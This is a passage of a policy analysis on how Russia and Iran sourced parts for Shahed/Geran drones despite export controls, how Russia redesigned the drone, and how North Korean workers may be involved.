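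None of these measures would clearly have kept the engine from Iran. The Wisconsin Project itself expects a licence rule would at best have delayed production in China. Mado had already been advertising its copy for six years by 2017, when the grounds for reviewing the takeover would have been strongest. Iran also had some choice of engines, since the smaller Shahed-131 uses a different Western design that Mado also sold.

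The engine was closer to a bottleneck for Russia, because no Russian company could make small engines in large numbers. But the supplier was in China, so the US and EU could blacklist it and had no way to close its factory.

### Where the electronics come from

In their joint report with Hayes, Conflict Armament Research's investigators describe nearly 2,000 components from 20 Iranian and Russian drones of the Shahed-136 type, recovered between 2022 and 2024. They could identify the brand of more than 1,400 components, and all but 15 of these carried foreign brands, from companies based in 13 countries. In Iranian drones generally, 48% of the recorded components had the marks of US-owned companies.

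These figures cover only the wreckage investigators can reach and the parts that survive. A part may not have been made in its brand's home country, since many chip companies have their products made abroad and some parts are counterfeit. A component count also gives a resistor that costs a few cents the same weight as a processor. Ukraine's military intelligence has a much larger database, which by March 2026 listed 5,534 foreign components from 190 Russian weapon units, according to DroneXL (2026). It is useful for identifying products and suppliers, but it is not a random sample either.

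Production dates show that Russia and Iran were getting newly made parts, not just using up old stocks. An Iranian Shahed recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a voltage converter made in the second week of January that year. The converter's manufacturer was based in China, so the part is evidence of a fast supply chain but not of a breach of Western controls. *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* (Daly, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a breach. It reports that a Geran-2 that hit Ivano-Frankivsk on 24 March 2026 contained a chip that the American company Analog Devices had produced four months earlier, along with Swiss, German and British chips made in 2025. Someone had deliberately damaged many of the markings.

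Parts are usually diverted after they leave the manufacturer, often at a distributor. Conflict Armament Research sent manufacturers more than 1,500 tracing requests about Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons and found no sign that any manufacturer had knowingly supplied the weapons programmes. Many replied that the part had not been subject to export controls when they sold it. Hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors, often by way of China or Hong Kong. The investigators see these distributors as choke points where one intervention could disrupt many supply chains. The smaller traders further along the chain are easier to replace, since a Hong Kong company doesn't need a physical office or a resident owner.

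The Kyiv Independent's investigation found that Western parts get into the drones in two ways. Some are imported as separate components. Customs records show that more than 20 Russian trading companies imported products of the German chipmaker Infineon in 2024 without the company's consent, although its distribution agreements prohibit resale to Russia.

Other components probably arrive inside Chinese equipment. The Austrian company ams-OSRAM delivered a motion sensor to a Hong Kong company in July 2024, and the sensor then went to a company in mainland China that ams-OSRAM regarded as the end user. It turned up in Ukraine inside the motor that moves a control surface on an Izhevsk drone. Russian customs records show no shipments of ams-OSRAM products after early 2024, so the sensor most likely entered Russia inside the finished motor.

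Making more of a drone in Russia can increase the number of foreign parts that investigators find in it, which makes it harder to measure how much each factory depends on foreign suppliers. Ukrainian intelligence counted 294 foreign parts in a drone from Alabuga and 112 in one from Izhevsk, even though the Alabuga drone contained more equipment assembled in Russia and the Izhevsk drone relied more on Chinese products. A factory that builds its own circuit boards has to buy many foreign chips for them, whereas a factory that buys the finished unit from China may add only one item to the count.

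Russia has replaced more of the foreign electronics in its missiles than in its drones. Russian products made up about a third of the components that Conflict Armament Research recorded in missiles, five times their share in drones. In one Kh-69 cruise missile, 29% of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023. Shorter delivery times for Russian parts may explain some of that increase, because the newest parts in any missile are likely to be those that travelled least. Even so, Russia seems better able to find domestic parts for a few expensive missiles than for thousands of cheap drones.

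### Lists of ordinary parts

After 2022, Western governments began listing the kinds of goods investigators were finding in the wreckage. The EU, Japan, Britain and the United States drew up the Common High Priority List, which now covers 50 customs categories in several tiers. Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits, which Russia can hardly make itself and only a few manufacturers produce. The lower tiers include radio equipment, navigation devices, bearings and machine tools.

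In 2023 the United States also applied its foreign direct product rule to a list of low-end goods that Iran wants for drones. The EU adopted a similar list for Iran. According to the Wisconsin Project, these lists overlap and together cover aircraft engines, avionics, ball bearings, chips and machine tools.

The Common High Priority List is meant to help companies and customs officers spot ordinary-looking goods that deserve a closer look. It is not itself a control list, and Hayes explains that other sanctions and control lists already covered the goods on it. Careful checks on a small order of cheap parts can cost more than the order earns, so the list is supposed to make careless sales riskier. British authorities have used it to demand proof that exporters checked their customers, under threat of prosecution for breaching the Russia sanctions. Hayes calls this enforcement by the back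 door, because an exporter who had no reasonable grounds for suspicion has a legal defence.

More than 90% of the components in a sample of Shahed-type drones and two missile types fell into the listed categories, and more than a quarter of the Shahed parts were in Tier 1. High overlap is expected, since governments compiled the list partly from such wreckage, but it does show that omissions are not the list's main problem. Hayes points out that many of the simpler goods come from countries that do not apply the list.

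Governments keep adding goods to their export controls. In 2026 the European Union extended its export bans to laboratory glassware, certain high-performance lubricants and energetic materials, some of which Russia had used in the war or in weapons production.

### How far imports fell

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so most researchers use the exports that other countries report. Most studies use one of two methods. The first compares how trade in sanctioned and unsanctioned goods changed after the invasion, and estimates the sanctions' effect from the difference. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with Russian customs records and company accounts. The second tracks the high-priority goods over time without a comparison group, as in *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), Astrov (2024), and the *Russian CHP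 Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) from the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute.

| Study | Goods | Period | Effect on imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | all sanctioned products | through 2023 | down 27%, after rerouting |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | high-priority products | 2021 to 2023 | other suppliers fully replaced 73% of product types |
| Astrov | high-priority products | 2021 to 2023 | 60% to 170% of the 2021 level |
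| Risinger and Hilgenstock | high-priority products | to 2025 | value down by more than half |

The last three rows are hard to reconcile. Emlinger and Lefebvre count product types, so a category of bearings weighs as much as a category of processors. Russia could replace most types and still fall short on a few valuable ones. Emlinger and Lefebvre could also compare exporters' figures with Russian customs declarations up to 2023, whereas the Kyiv researchers rely on exporters' figures alone. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) acknowledged in an earlier edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that this method systematically undercounts evasion. The United Arab Emirates, for example, publishes no usable figures, although it supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023. The reported fall of more than half is therefore probably overstated, by an unknown amount.

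The studies agree more on where the goods come from. China's share of the high-priority imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75% or more. Direct shipments from the sanctioning countries almost disappeared, and Russia had the most trouble replacing the Tier 1 chips. It had bought these mainly through the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Purchases jumped to $63 million that December, which looks like stockpiling before the invasion. Hong Kong later became the largest source, but it barely replaced even the Dutch supplies, and some of the chips it sold were probably Western goods resold at a mark-up.

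Russia found new suppliers of bearings and optical parts, which many more countries make, in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its imports probably fell very little. That contrast fits the idea that controls work best where there are few suppliers. Machine tools are an exception. Russia used to buy the vast majority of them from the sanctioning countries, which include the leading makers. Yet this is the only tier in which Russia's imports have grown, because Chinese suppliers replaced them.

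All the trade figures cover much more than the drone programme. A customs category such as "processors and controllers" includes chips for washing machines as well as for navigation units. Egorov and colleagues' 27% figure is for all sanctioned products, and the bans applied to 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. None of the studies measured deliveries to Alabuga or Izhevsk.

### The price of evasion

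Researchers agree that Russia now pays more for sanctioned goods. In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025), economists at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, compared the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion. They found that sanctioned goods had become more expensive, often drastically, even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. According to later figures from the institute, reported by Fortune (2025), Chinese prices for sanctioned goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that prices of similar goods sold to other countries rose by 9%.

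For example, the value of Chinese ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% in those years while the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price doubled. Looking only at the value of trade would therefore give the false impression that Russia was getting far more bearings.

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that Russia paid Chinese suppliers a premium of about 300% in 2025, which means it paid around four times as much as China's other customers. Their figure is higher than the Finnish one partly because it compares buyers at one time, whereas the Finnish figure measures a change over three years. Their figure also includes a premium that Russia already paid in 2021, perhaps because it bought better goods or smaller batches. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war and has recently fallen. Risinger and Hilgenstock present these results as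 descriptive and warn that they depend heavily on how one combines products and treats extreme prices.

Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that high-priority goods became 122% more expensive for Russia. They found that the extra cost of shipping and insurance explained only part of the general rise in import prices, and they did not think that middlemen reselling Western goods could account for it either. The most likely explanation is that the remaining sellers widened their profit margins after their Western competitors left. If so, much of what the controls cost Russia has become profit for Chinese exporters.

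A senior Western sanctions official, quoted by UNITED24 Media, argued that an 80% price increase almost halves what Russia can buy. That is roughly right for a fixed budget, which would buy 44% less. But Russia can move money to drones from elsewhere, and imported parts make up only some of a drone's cost. If they made up half the cost of a $35,000 drone, an 87% rise in their price would bring the total to about $50,000, still about a quarter of the $193,000 that Russia agreed to pay Iran for each drone. A similar mark-up on AI chips would hurt a data centre's builder more, because chips make up a larger share of the cost.

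### Whether the drones got worse

Several economists infer from the origin of Russia's replacement imports that their quality is lower. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that before the invasion, goods from the sanctioning countries cost Russia 78% more on average than the same types of goods from elsewhere. They take the new suppliers' lower prices as a sign of lower quality. Astrov also sees a shift towards lower-quality suppliers in China, Turkey and Kazakhstan. Low prices are weak evidence of lower quality, however, since they may reflect cheap labour or large-scale production.

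The drones offer little evidence that switching to Chinese parts has made them less reliable. Daly compared a Geran-2 from March 2026 with one recovered in February 2025 and found that Chinese parts had replaced some of the simpler foreign ones, while the chips for flight control and communication were still Western. CSIS analysts judged the Izhevsk drones better made than Alabuga's, even though the Izhevsk drones rely more heavily on Chinese products. Chinese parts may still fail more often, but nobody has published failure rates that would show whether they do.

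### The dispute over whether the controls worked

Russia's monthly output of armed drones rose roughly thirteenfold in two years, and the drones still contained Western chips. Critics cite this as evidence that the export controls failed. *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (2025) uses an economic model to show how rerouting goods through third countries can weaken an export ban. The model divides the world into the sanctioning countries, Russia and everyone else, and assumes that the last group will pass on banned goods. Because of that assumption, the model cannot by itself show how much third countries did this for drone parts.

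The implicit assumption is that effective controls would have kept Russia from mass-producing the drone. That is a fair test if the aim was to deny Russia the weapon altogether. Emlinger and Lefebvre reject that test for most goods, arguing that a group of countries acting without the rest of the world can rarely do more than make trade expensive.

The other side compares Russia's position with what it would be if the country could still buy freely from Germany, Japan and the United States. A country expanding its arms industry would normally import more chips and machine tools than before the war, so even a return to the pre-war level could be a loss. Egorov and colleagues provide the best evidence of wider harm. Companies that had relied on soon-to-be-sanctioned imports lost 14% of their output through 2023, and competitors did not make up the difference. Companies in the military supply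 chain suffered similar losses. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) concludes that sanctions have raised Russia's costs but cannot replace financial and material support for Ukraine.

Shortages caused by export controls do not necessarily mean fewer drones. If the state supplies the drone factories first, the shortages fall on other buyers, perhaps makers of civilian machinery. The drones also require relatively few parts. At 3,000 drones a month and 294 foreign parts in each, Russia would need fewer than 900,000 parts a month, many of them tiny and cheap. Risinger and colleagues found that even before the war Russia took an almost negligible share of the sanctioning countries' exports of high-priority goods, so diverting a small share of those exports could be enough to supply the drone factories.

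The worst shortage also came too early to do much harm to the programme. Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell to well under half their earlier level in the months after the invasion, but had begun to recover through China by late 2022. Alabuga didn't start supplying the army until April 2023. Its managers reported a 37-day delay that February, but this was partly due to missing Iranian documents. None of the trade studies estimates how long the controls delayed production or how many fewer drones were built because of them.

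Pressure on third countries has sometimes worked quickly. India's sales to Russia of one group of high-priority electronics fell from $137 million in August 2024 to $7 million in September. In July, the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks that they could lose access to the American financial system if they handled payments for such sales. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop largely to this threat, though they also mention efforts by India and Russia to balance their trade.

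China is a much harder target. The sanctions lawyer Alex Prezanti told the Kyiv Independent that the EU would probably not restrict its own exports to China to stop diversion, because that would amount to a trade war. A central point in the Wisconsin Project's advice is that controls on dual-use goods for Iran or Russia cannot work unless they also cover China, but the organization does not claim to know how to do that without separating the Chinese and Western economies.

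## Russia's redesign of the drone

Western export controls targeted the drone that Iran sold to Russia in 2022. Russia has since replaced its navigation system and added a radio link, and in 2026 it began using jet-powered versions with new airframes. In *From Shahed to Geran*, Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera of CSIS trace these changes through recovered drones. They find most of the parts unimpressive and attribute Russia's success to how quickly it tries out changes and adopts those that work. Other technical reporting mostly supports their dates. But much of it comes from Ukraine's military intelligence and from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who examines downed drones, so the accounts are not fully independent.

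Each series of Geran drones is marked with its own letter. The first Gerans, marked M, came from Iran. Alabuga's earliest drones, marked Ы, were assembled from Iranian kits and were almost identical to the first Gerans. In its К series, the Izhevsk plant replaced the airframe's honeycomb lining with foam, which may make the drone harder to detect by radar. It also replaced the Iranian flight controller with a simpler Russian one and fitted Chinese copies of the piston engine. The five series that followed all kept the shape of the Iranian airframe.

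### Antennas that resist jamming

Ukraine jams or imitates satellite-navigation signals to send the drones off course. A drone can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates its position from its own measured movements, but the errors build up over hours of flight. Russia's main countermeasure is an antenna with several small elements. It detects the direction of the jamming and blocks reception from there while still receiving the satellites. The number of interference sources it can block is at most one fewer than its number of elements, so four elements can block up to three jammers and 16 can block up to 15.

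| Date seen on Gerans | Antenna | Elements | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nasir | 4 | Iran |
| mid-2023 | Kometa-M4 | 4 | Russia |
| January 2025 | circular | 8 | China |
| March 2025 | two rings | 16 | China |
| mid-2025 | four-by-four grid | 16 | China |
| mid-2025 | Kometa-M8 and M12 | 8 and 12 | Russia |
| late 2025 | Kometa-M16 | 16 | Russia |

Russia's first eight-element antenna may have performed poorly. Ukraine's interception rate for Gerans rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. A Ukrainian analyst shared on Telegram what appears to be a Russian technical report, which attributes the rise to the eight-element Kometa-R8. Its designers had apparently placed two four-element units side by side, and the report recommends arranging the elements in a circle instead. The antenna that appeared on Gerans the following January was circular.

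However, CSIS could not establish whether Gerans ever carried the flawed version. Militarnyi's *Russians have strengthened the protection of the bomb signal* describes an eight-element Kometa found in the wreckage of glide bombs in March 2024 and mentions its use on Gerans only as a possibility. If Gerans still carried the four-element version that spring, the flaw cannot explain the 97%, and better Ukrainian jamming or more air-defence guns are more likely causes.

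Iran still appeared to be involved. In June 2025 Beskrestnov examined an unusual white drone with an eight-element antenna that seemed to be new and Iranian. Experts quoted in The Independent's *Drone hunters in Ukraine find new sophisticated technology* considered its labels consistent with Iranian practice but not conclusive. They thought Iran might have sold the drone to Russia to test in combat. By then Chinese suppliers were providing antennas with 16 elements.

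The extra antenna elements probably kept the drones usable as Ukraine's jamming improved, but they did not make them immune to it. In early 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force official said that electronic warfare could still neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

Izhevsk relied mainly on Russian antennas, while Alabuga bought Chinese ones. For Nordsint's *Geraniums in bloom* (2026), an investigator posed as a Russian military contractor and contacted Harxon, a Chinese maker of navigation antennas. Harxon's representative passed the order to NavX, and a NavX salesman confirmed that the company worked with Alabuga. NavX quoted about $8,000 for an eight-element antenna and $16,000 for a 16-element one. The higher price is nearly a quarter of the $70,000 that Ukrainian intelligence estimates a Geran-2 costs, though Alabuga may pay less because it buys far more antennas.

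Chinese law prohibits exporting dual-use goods to military users, but labels on captured antennas of the same models described them as parts for farm machinery. Harxon denied the allegations and said the salesman was not its employee and had acted on his own, but Nordsint had found him listed as Harxon's overseas sales manager. As of May 2026, no country had sanctioned Harxon itself.

The Geran-2's new antennas also contained fewer chips that Western controls could restrict. Ukrainian intelligence found only two American chips in them, according to Ukrinform's *Russia replacing American components in Shahed drones with Chinese ones*. The NavX salesman said his company's antennas contained almost nothing from outside China.

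### From preset targets to remote control

The original drone flew to its programmed coordinates and sent nothing back. In November 2023 Ukrainian forces recovered one carrying a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box. The box was taped to a tail fin, along with two antennas and a portable power bank. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem was meant to report the drone's position over Ukraine's own mobile network. If the signal stopped before the drone reached its target, Russian planners could infer that air defences were nearby and route later drones around them.

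By early 2025 Alabuga had turned the idea into a standard unit with a cheap Raspberry Pi computer and two modems from the Chinese company ZTE. Almost all Gerans carried the unit by June, and by the end of the year it had moved from the outside of the drone to the inside. In *Networking the Shahed*, Luftlage reports that nearly all the Geran-2s it observed had the same flat antennas and that Alabuga's airframes had openings for the cables, which also suggests a factory design. Luftlage found no evidence, though, that Russia could steer the drones continuously over mobile networks.

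Russia linked its drones through a mesh radio network. Each drone with a mesh modem relays signals to others nearby, and if one drops out, the data can take another route. Russia first tested the system on the Gerbera, a cheap foam decoy, and by mid-2025 had put the same modems and thermal cameras on Geran-2s. This let an operator watch live video and choose a new target, including a moving one. In December 2025 these drones hit a Turkish cargo ship near Odesa and reportedly a moving train in north-western Ukraine.

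CSIS reports that Gerans of all series were part of the network by early 2026, though not necessarily every drone. The remotely controlled strikes that Luftlage describes took place about 70 to 140 km from Belarus or territory under Russian control, a small fraction of the drone's range. The network needs enough drones in the air to relay signals, and the equipment adds considerably to the cost. Militarnyi's *Russians Supplied with Chinese Radio Modems for Geran-5 Kamikaze Drones* gives a price of $8,000 for the usual modem, the XK-F358 from the Chinese company Xingkai Tech.

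Luftlage thought Russia would find it hard to replace this modem, because all the modems observed seemed to come from one producer. But Beskrestnov had already found modems on several Shaheds that came from another manufacturer and used different frequencies, according to Haladei (2025), in *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control*. Russia had therefore at least begun to find alternatives.

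Satellite internet was a less successful experiment. In September 2024 Ukrainian media reported a downed Geran with a terminal for Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. CSIS describes this as a trial that Russia dropped. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026) also says Russia did not scale it up at the time, but reports that Starlink returned on Russian drones in late 2025 and was common by January, with Shaheds among the drones that carried it. Beskrestnov, quoted in Kyiv Post's *More Russian Drones Spotted with Starlink*, said in January that he knew of Starlink on only two other types of drone and expected Shaheds to follow.

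SpaceX began cutting off Russian users in late January, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Starlink in strike drones that reached Kyiv*, and Ukraine announced that only approved terminals would work on its territory. SpaceX could do this because Starlink terminals don't work without its network. The maker of an antenna or engine can't disable it this way after delivery. Similarly, an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user, but it cannot recall weights that someone has already downloaded.

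### Jet engines and new airframes

As Ukraine got better at shooting down propeller-driven Gerans, partly with small interceptor drones, Russia turned to jet engines. Iran already had a jet version, the Shahed-238, which had appeared in Ukraine by January 2024. The drone specialist Fabian Hinz told the Associated Press that its engine, which also powers Iranian cruise missiles, was probably too expensive for nightly attacks. Russia developed its own version, the Geran-3, with a turbojet from the Chinese company Telefly.

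| Drone | First reported | Airframe | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 | September 2022 | Iranian | about 185 km/h |
| Geran-3 | early 2025 | Iranian, with a jet engine | 300 to 480 km/h |
| Geran-5 | January 2026 | tubular body, straight wings | about 600 km/h |
| Geran-4 | May 2026 | reinforced triangular wing | about 500 km/h |

The Geran-3 was in some ways a step back from Iran's jet-powered Shahed-238. Sutton's *Guide To Russian Shahed / Geran Strike Drones* shows that Iran had given the Shahed-238 a more streamlined nose and an updated wing, whereas Russia mostly changed the engine. Sutton puts the Geran-3's speed at about 300 km/h, and CSIS puts it at up to 480 km/h. The airframe was too weak for sustained fast flight and sharp manoeuvres. Ukrainian intelligence reported in August 2026 that Russia had stopped producing it.

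For the Geran-4, Russian engineers strengthened the airframe and built the wings into the central body. Khomenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Intelligence Reveals Russia’s New Jet-Powered Geran-4 Drone Built to Evade Interceptors*, reports that the drone can manoeuvre at 300 to 400 km/h and carry a warhead of up to 90 kg. Ukrainian intelligence found two types of more powerful Telefly engine in these drones, one of which it had already seen in the Geran-5. The electronics were largely the same as in Alabuga's earlier drones, so the plant could change the airframe without redesigning everything inside it.

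The Geran-5 looks more like a cruise missile than a Shahed. It also resembles an older Iranian drone, the Karrar. Newdick (2026), in *Russia’s New Geran-5 Long-Range Kamikaze Drone Could Be Air-Launched*, quotes Ukrainian intelligence as doubting that the design is Russia's own, though direct Iranian help remains unproven. Russia has clearly overtaken Iran in production and in how quickly it changes its drones, and Iran has reportedly asked for the latest Gerans. But Russia may still have been borrowing Iranian ideas in 2026.

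Making the drone faster shortened its range. The Geran-4 can reach targets up to 450 km away, compared with at least 2,000 km for the original drone. On long flights, jet drones have to slow to about the speed of a normal Shahed to save fuel, which means interceptor drones can catch them, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). An air-defence officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times* said the Geran-3 was also easier to detect on radar and vulnerable to shoulder-fired missiles.

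Russia still switched to jet-powered drones very quickly. It launched 300 in June 2026 and about 1,500 in July, according to Meduza's *Why Russia’s jet-powered ‘Geran’ drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). It launched 2,800 in August, according to Ukrainian Air Force figures reported in Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026).

The previous winter, Ukraine had shot down 95% to 98% of propeller-driven drones. By late October it was stopping nearly 60% of Geran-4s, and up to 80% in some attacks, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026). Jets made up 44% of the force in November. If Ukraine stopped 95% of propeller drones and 60% of jets, it would have intercepted about 80% of that force. Owl Insight's count for that month was 82%, so the switch to jets could account for most of the decline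 in the interception rate.

Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) points out that the jets lack the older Gerans' main advantage, their low cost. At the reported interception rates, however, a jet is eight times as likely as a Geran-2 to get through, so it could cost up to eight times as much without raising the cost of each drone that gets past the defences. This comparison leaves out targets beyond the jets' range, for which Russia still needs the slower drones.

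### From cheap trial to standard equipment

The 4G modem best shows how Russia develops the drone. Someone at Alabuga, possibly students from its polytechnic, attached commercial parts to a finished drone, and Russia launched it. The factory then standardised what worked. CSIS attributes the speed of this process to direct contact between operators and engineers, two plants working on separate designs, and permission to change drones on the factory floor without lengthy certification.

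A one-way drone suits this way of working because Russia will lose it anyway. At 5,000 launches a month, a trial on 50 drones would use only 1% of the total. Learning what happened is difficult because the wreckage falls in Ukraine. The modem also helped with this by transmitting information that Russia could use to track losses and plan better routes.

CSIS says Russia turns operators' needs into new equipment in weeks, but its own dates show that larger changes took much longer. It cites a Geran shot down on 15 October 2025 whose satellite receiver had been installed a week earlier. That shows how fast drones went from the factory to the front, but little about how long a new design took. New antennas appeared every two or three months in the first half of 2025. The modem took more than a year to become standard and about 19 months to reach almost every drone. Russia tested the Geran-4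 before January 2026 but did not use it in combat until May. UNITED24 Media puts the path from experimental jets to 3,000 a month at about two and a half years.

The record also overrepresents successful changes. Investigators will find a modem that Russia fits to thousands of drones in many wrecks, but they may never find a failed experiment that flew only twice. CSIS wrote its study partly to show why American weapons procurement is too slow, so it had a reason to emphasise the fastest examples. Even so, a few months per antenna is fast compared with the years governments often need to agree on changes to export controls.

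### What a control on the original drone leaves out

A licence or embargo can stop the transfer of a particular drone, drawing or part. But by 2026 Russia's most dangerous Gerans depended on Chinese jet engines, antennas and modems that were not in the drone Iran had sold to Russia. Controls on AI models face a similar problem if the recipient can improve the version it obtained, although large improvements may require more chips and training skill.

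The Missile Technology Control Regime would not treat the new drones more strictly either, because its thresholds do not depend on speed or resistance to jamming. The heaviest load that CSIS describes, two warheads stacked in an Izhevsk drone, weighs just over 100 kg, about a fifth of the payload threshold.

The redesign created some new openings for export controls, because mesh modems, jamming-resistant antennas and small turbojets come from far fewer companies than the ordinary electronics in the first Shaheds. An analyst who writes as Tatarigami, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, wants Ukraine's allies to extend the controls to modem makers and look beyond individual firms. That would make it harder for a supplier to carry on under another name, as Harxon allegedly did through NavX. But as with the piston engine, the factories are in China, where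 Western governments cannot close them.

The opportunity may also be brief. UNITED24 Media's *Chinese Jet Engines Gave Russia’s Geran Drones a Deadlier Upgrade* notes that, by China's own account of its export rules, Telefly engines should not have reached Russia. In October 2026, UNITED24 Media reported that Alabuga had begun fitting its own version of the engine, much as Iran had copied the Limbach. Production still relies heavily on Chinese parts, so China could disrupt it by enforcing its export rules, but blocking sales of complete engines would no longer be enough.

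## Transfer to North Korea, return to Iran and copies elsewhere

Russia bought the ability to make the drone from Iran, and by 2025 Ukraine was accusing it of passing that ability on to North Korea. No leaked contract describes this second transfer. The public evidence is mainly intelligence claims, satellite images of housing and a report by eleven governments. The evidence for North Koreans making drones in Russia is fairly strong, but the evidence for anyone making Russian drones in North Korea is much weaker.

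### The reported production agreement

The claim about production in North Korea comes from Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence. In an interview on 7 June 2025 for The War Zone's *Russia Giving North Korea Shahed-136 Attack Drone Production Capability*, he described an agreement to begin creating the capacity to make Gerans and Garpiyas, the Izhevsk version, in North Korea. Asked how many drones this would involve, he said only that Russia and North Korea had just agreed to start organising production, which is less than the article's headline suggests.

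Budanov also said that Russian and North Korean specialists had already worked together to make North Korea's KN-23 ballistic missiles more accurate. The missiles missed by several kilometres when Russia began firing them at Ukraine, and he said they now hit their targets. That makes help with drones more plausible, but this evidence also comes from the Ukrainian government. Ukraine knows a great deal about Russia's arms industry, but it also has a reason to persuade South Korea and Japan that the war threatens them.

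South Korea's National Intelligence Service was more cautious. According to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Deployed Troops Transferring Drone Operation Skills and Tactics in Russia*, the service was monitoring the "possibility" of drone cooperation in 2025. The newspaper also reported signs that North Korean soldiers in Russia were learning to pilot drones and use them in battle. Those skills are useful to an army but of little help in setting up a factory for long-range drones.

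### How many North Koreans work at Alabuga

The often-repeated figure of 12,000 workers comes from a plan that Ukrainian military intelligence reported on 14 November 2025, under which Russia would bring about that many North Koreans to Alabuga by the end of the year. According to its statement, which CSIS reproduces, officials met a North Korean recruiting company in late October, and Russia promised about $2.50 an hour for shifts of at least 12 hours. Long War Journal's *North Korean workers to make Russian drones, Ukrainian intel says* points out that this partly matches a June report by the Japanese broadcaster NHK, which cited Western and Russian diplomatic sources as saying that North Korea intended to send 25,000.

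Later publications made the figure sound firmer than it was. In March 2026 CSIS mentioned reports of up to 12,000 recruits but called the nature and extent of North Korean involvement unknown. In May the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, cited CSIS when it wrote that satellite images and intelligence pointed to about 12,000 North Koreans working at the plant. In October Victor Cha of CSIS and Joseph Kim of the George W. Bush Institute used the figure again, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026). All three relied on the Ukrainian claim, so they do not independently confirm it.

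Satellite images provide some independent support for the reported deployment of North Korean workers. *Alabuga*, an analysis by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, discusses new prefabricated dormitories in the zone, which the Institute for Science and International Security estimated could house up to 13,840 people. 38 North thinks the tiny rooms would put off students and the women recruited through Alabuga Start, but notes that they resemble the quarters of North Korean workers in Chinese factories. The analysis, published in December 2025, still described the deployment as unconfirmed, and images of dormitories cannot show the residents' nationality.

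Better evidence came on 16 September 2026 from the eleven governments that took over monitoring UN sanctions on North Korea. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) states without qualification that North Koreans are making military drones in Russia, including at Alabuga. The team used its members' own information as well as published reports, and it notified 35 countries in advance so they could respond. It says it cannot verify everything in the media reports it cites, but it has high confidence in its findings. Its members include several of Ukraine's main backers and may have relied partly on Ukrainian intelligence, but eleven governments now endorse a claim that came mostly from one government in 2025.

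The team's numbers are less certain. It estimates that between 15,000 and 30,000 North Koreans were working in Russia at the end of 2025. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) and Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026) both report the team's estimate that as many as 25,000 work in the drone industry. That figure is best treated as an upper limit. It exceeds the low estimate for all North Korean workers in Russia and is five-sixths of the high one, although many of those workers are in construction. It is also the number NHK had reported as a plan 15 months earlier.

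| Claim | Main source | Other support | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Koreans make drones in Russia | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | Ukrainian intelligence; new housing | well supported |
| About 12,000 of them work at Alabuga | Ukrainian intelligence | dormitories of about the right size | plausible, but no independent count |
| Up to 25,000 work in Russia's drone industry | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | NHK's earlier report of a plan | upper limit |
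| Russia agreed to help set up production in North Korea | Budanov | similar reported help with missiles | unconfirmed |
| Technicians will take production skills home | Cha and Kim; 38 North | the recruiter's links to the arms trade | likely, but a forecast |

### What the workers can take home

Money alone could explain why North Korea sends the workers, although it could earn similar sums by sending people to building sites. The monitoring team estimates that each North Korean worker in Russia earns about $7,500 a year and that the North Korean state takes 80% to 90% of it. At that rate, 12,000 workers would earn about $90 million a year, roughly a twentieth of what Russia agreed to pay Iran for the drone programme.

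The choice of recruiter suggests that North Korea may want more than wages. Ukraine identified the recruiter as Jihyang Technology Trade Company, which is one of the names Green Pine, an arms exporter under international sanctions, uses. According to Long War Journal, UN experts and the US government attributed about half of North Korea's arms exports to Green Pine. 38 North reports that Green Pine also has established links to Iranian defence companies.

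Most assembly workers would learn only a small part of the process, because Alabuga had divided production into tasks simple enough for teenagers. Someone who spends a year fitting one component may know nothing about the flight controller. A group of these workers returning home could still help a new factory reach full speed sooner, because the factory would not have to train everyone from scratch.

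Engineers, technicians and supervisors could contribute much more than assemblers. They know how the tasks fit together, which faults recur, how to test a finished drone and which suppliers deliver on time. Alabuga started with a few hundred people trained in Iran, although it also had Iranian documents and parts. A few dozen well-placed North Korean engineers could therefore matter more than thousands of assemblers.

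Cha and Kim expect technicians to return with experience of mass production and of Russia's changes to the drone. CSIS thinks it more likely than not that North Korean designers and engineers have at least visited the plant. It infers this from the two countries' wider military cooperation and does not report a visit.

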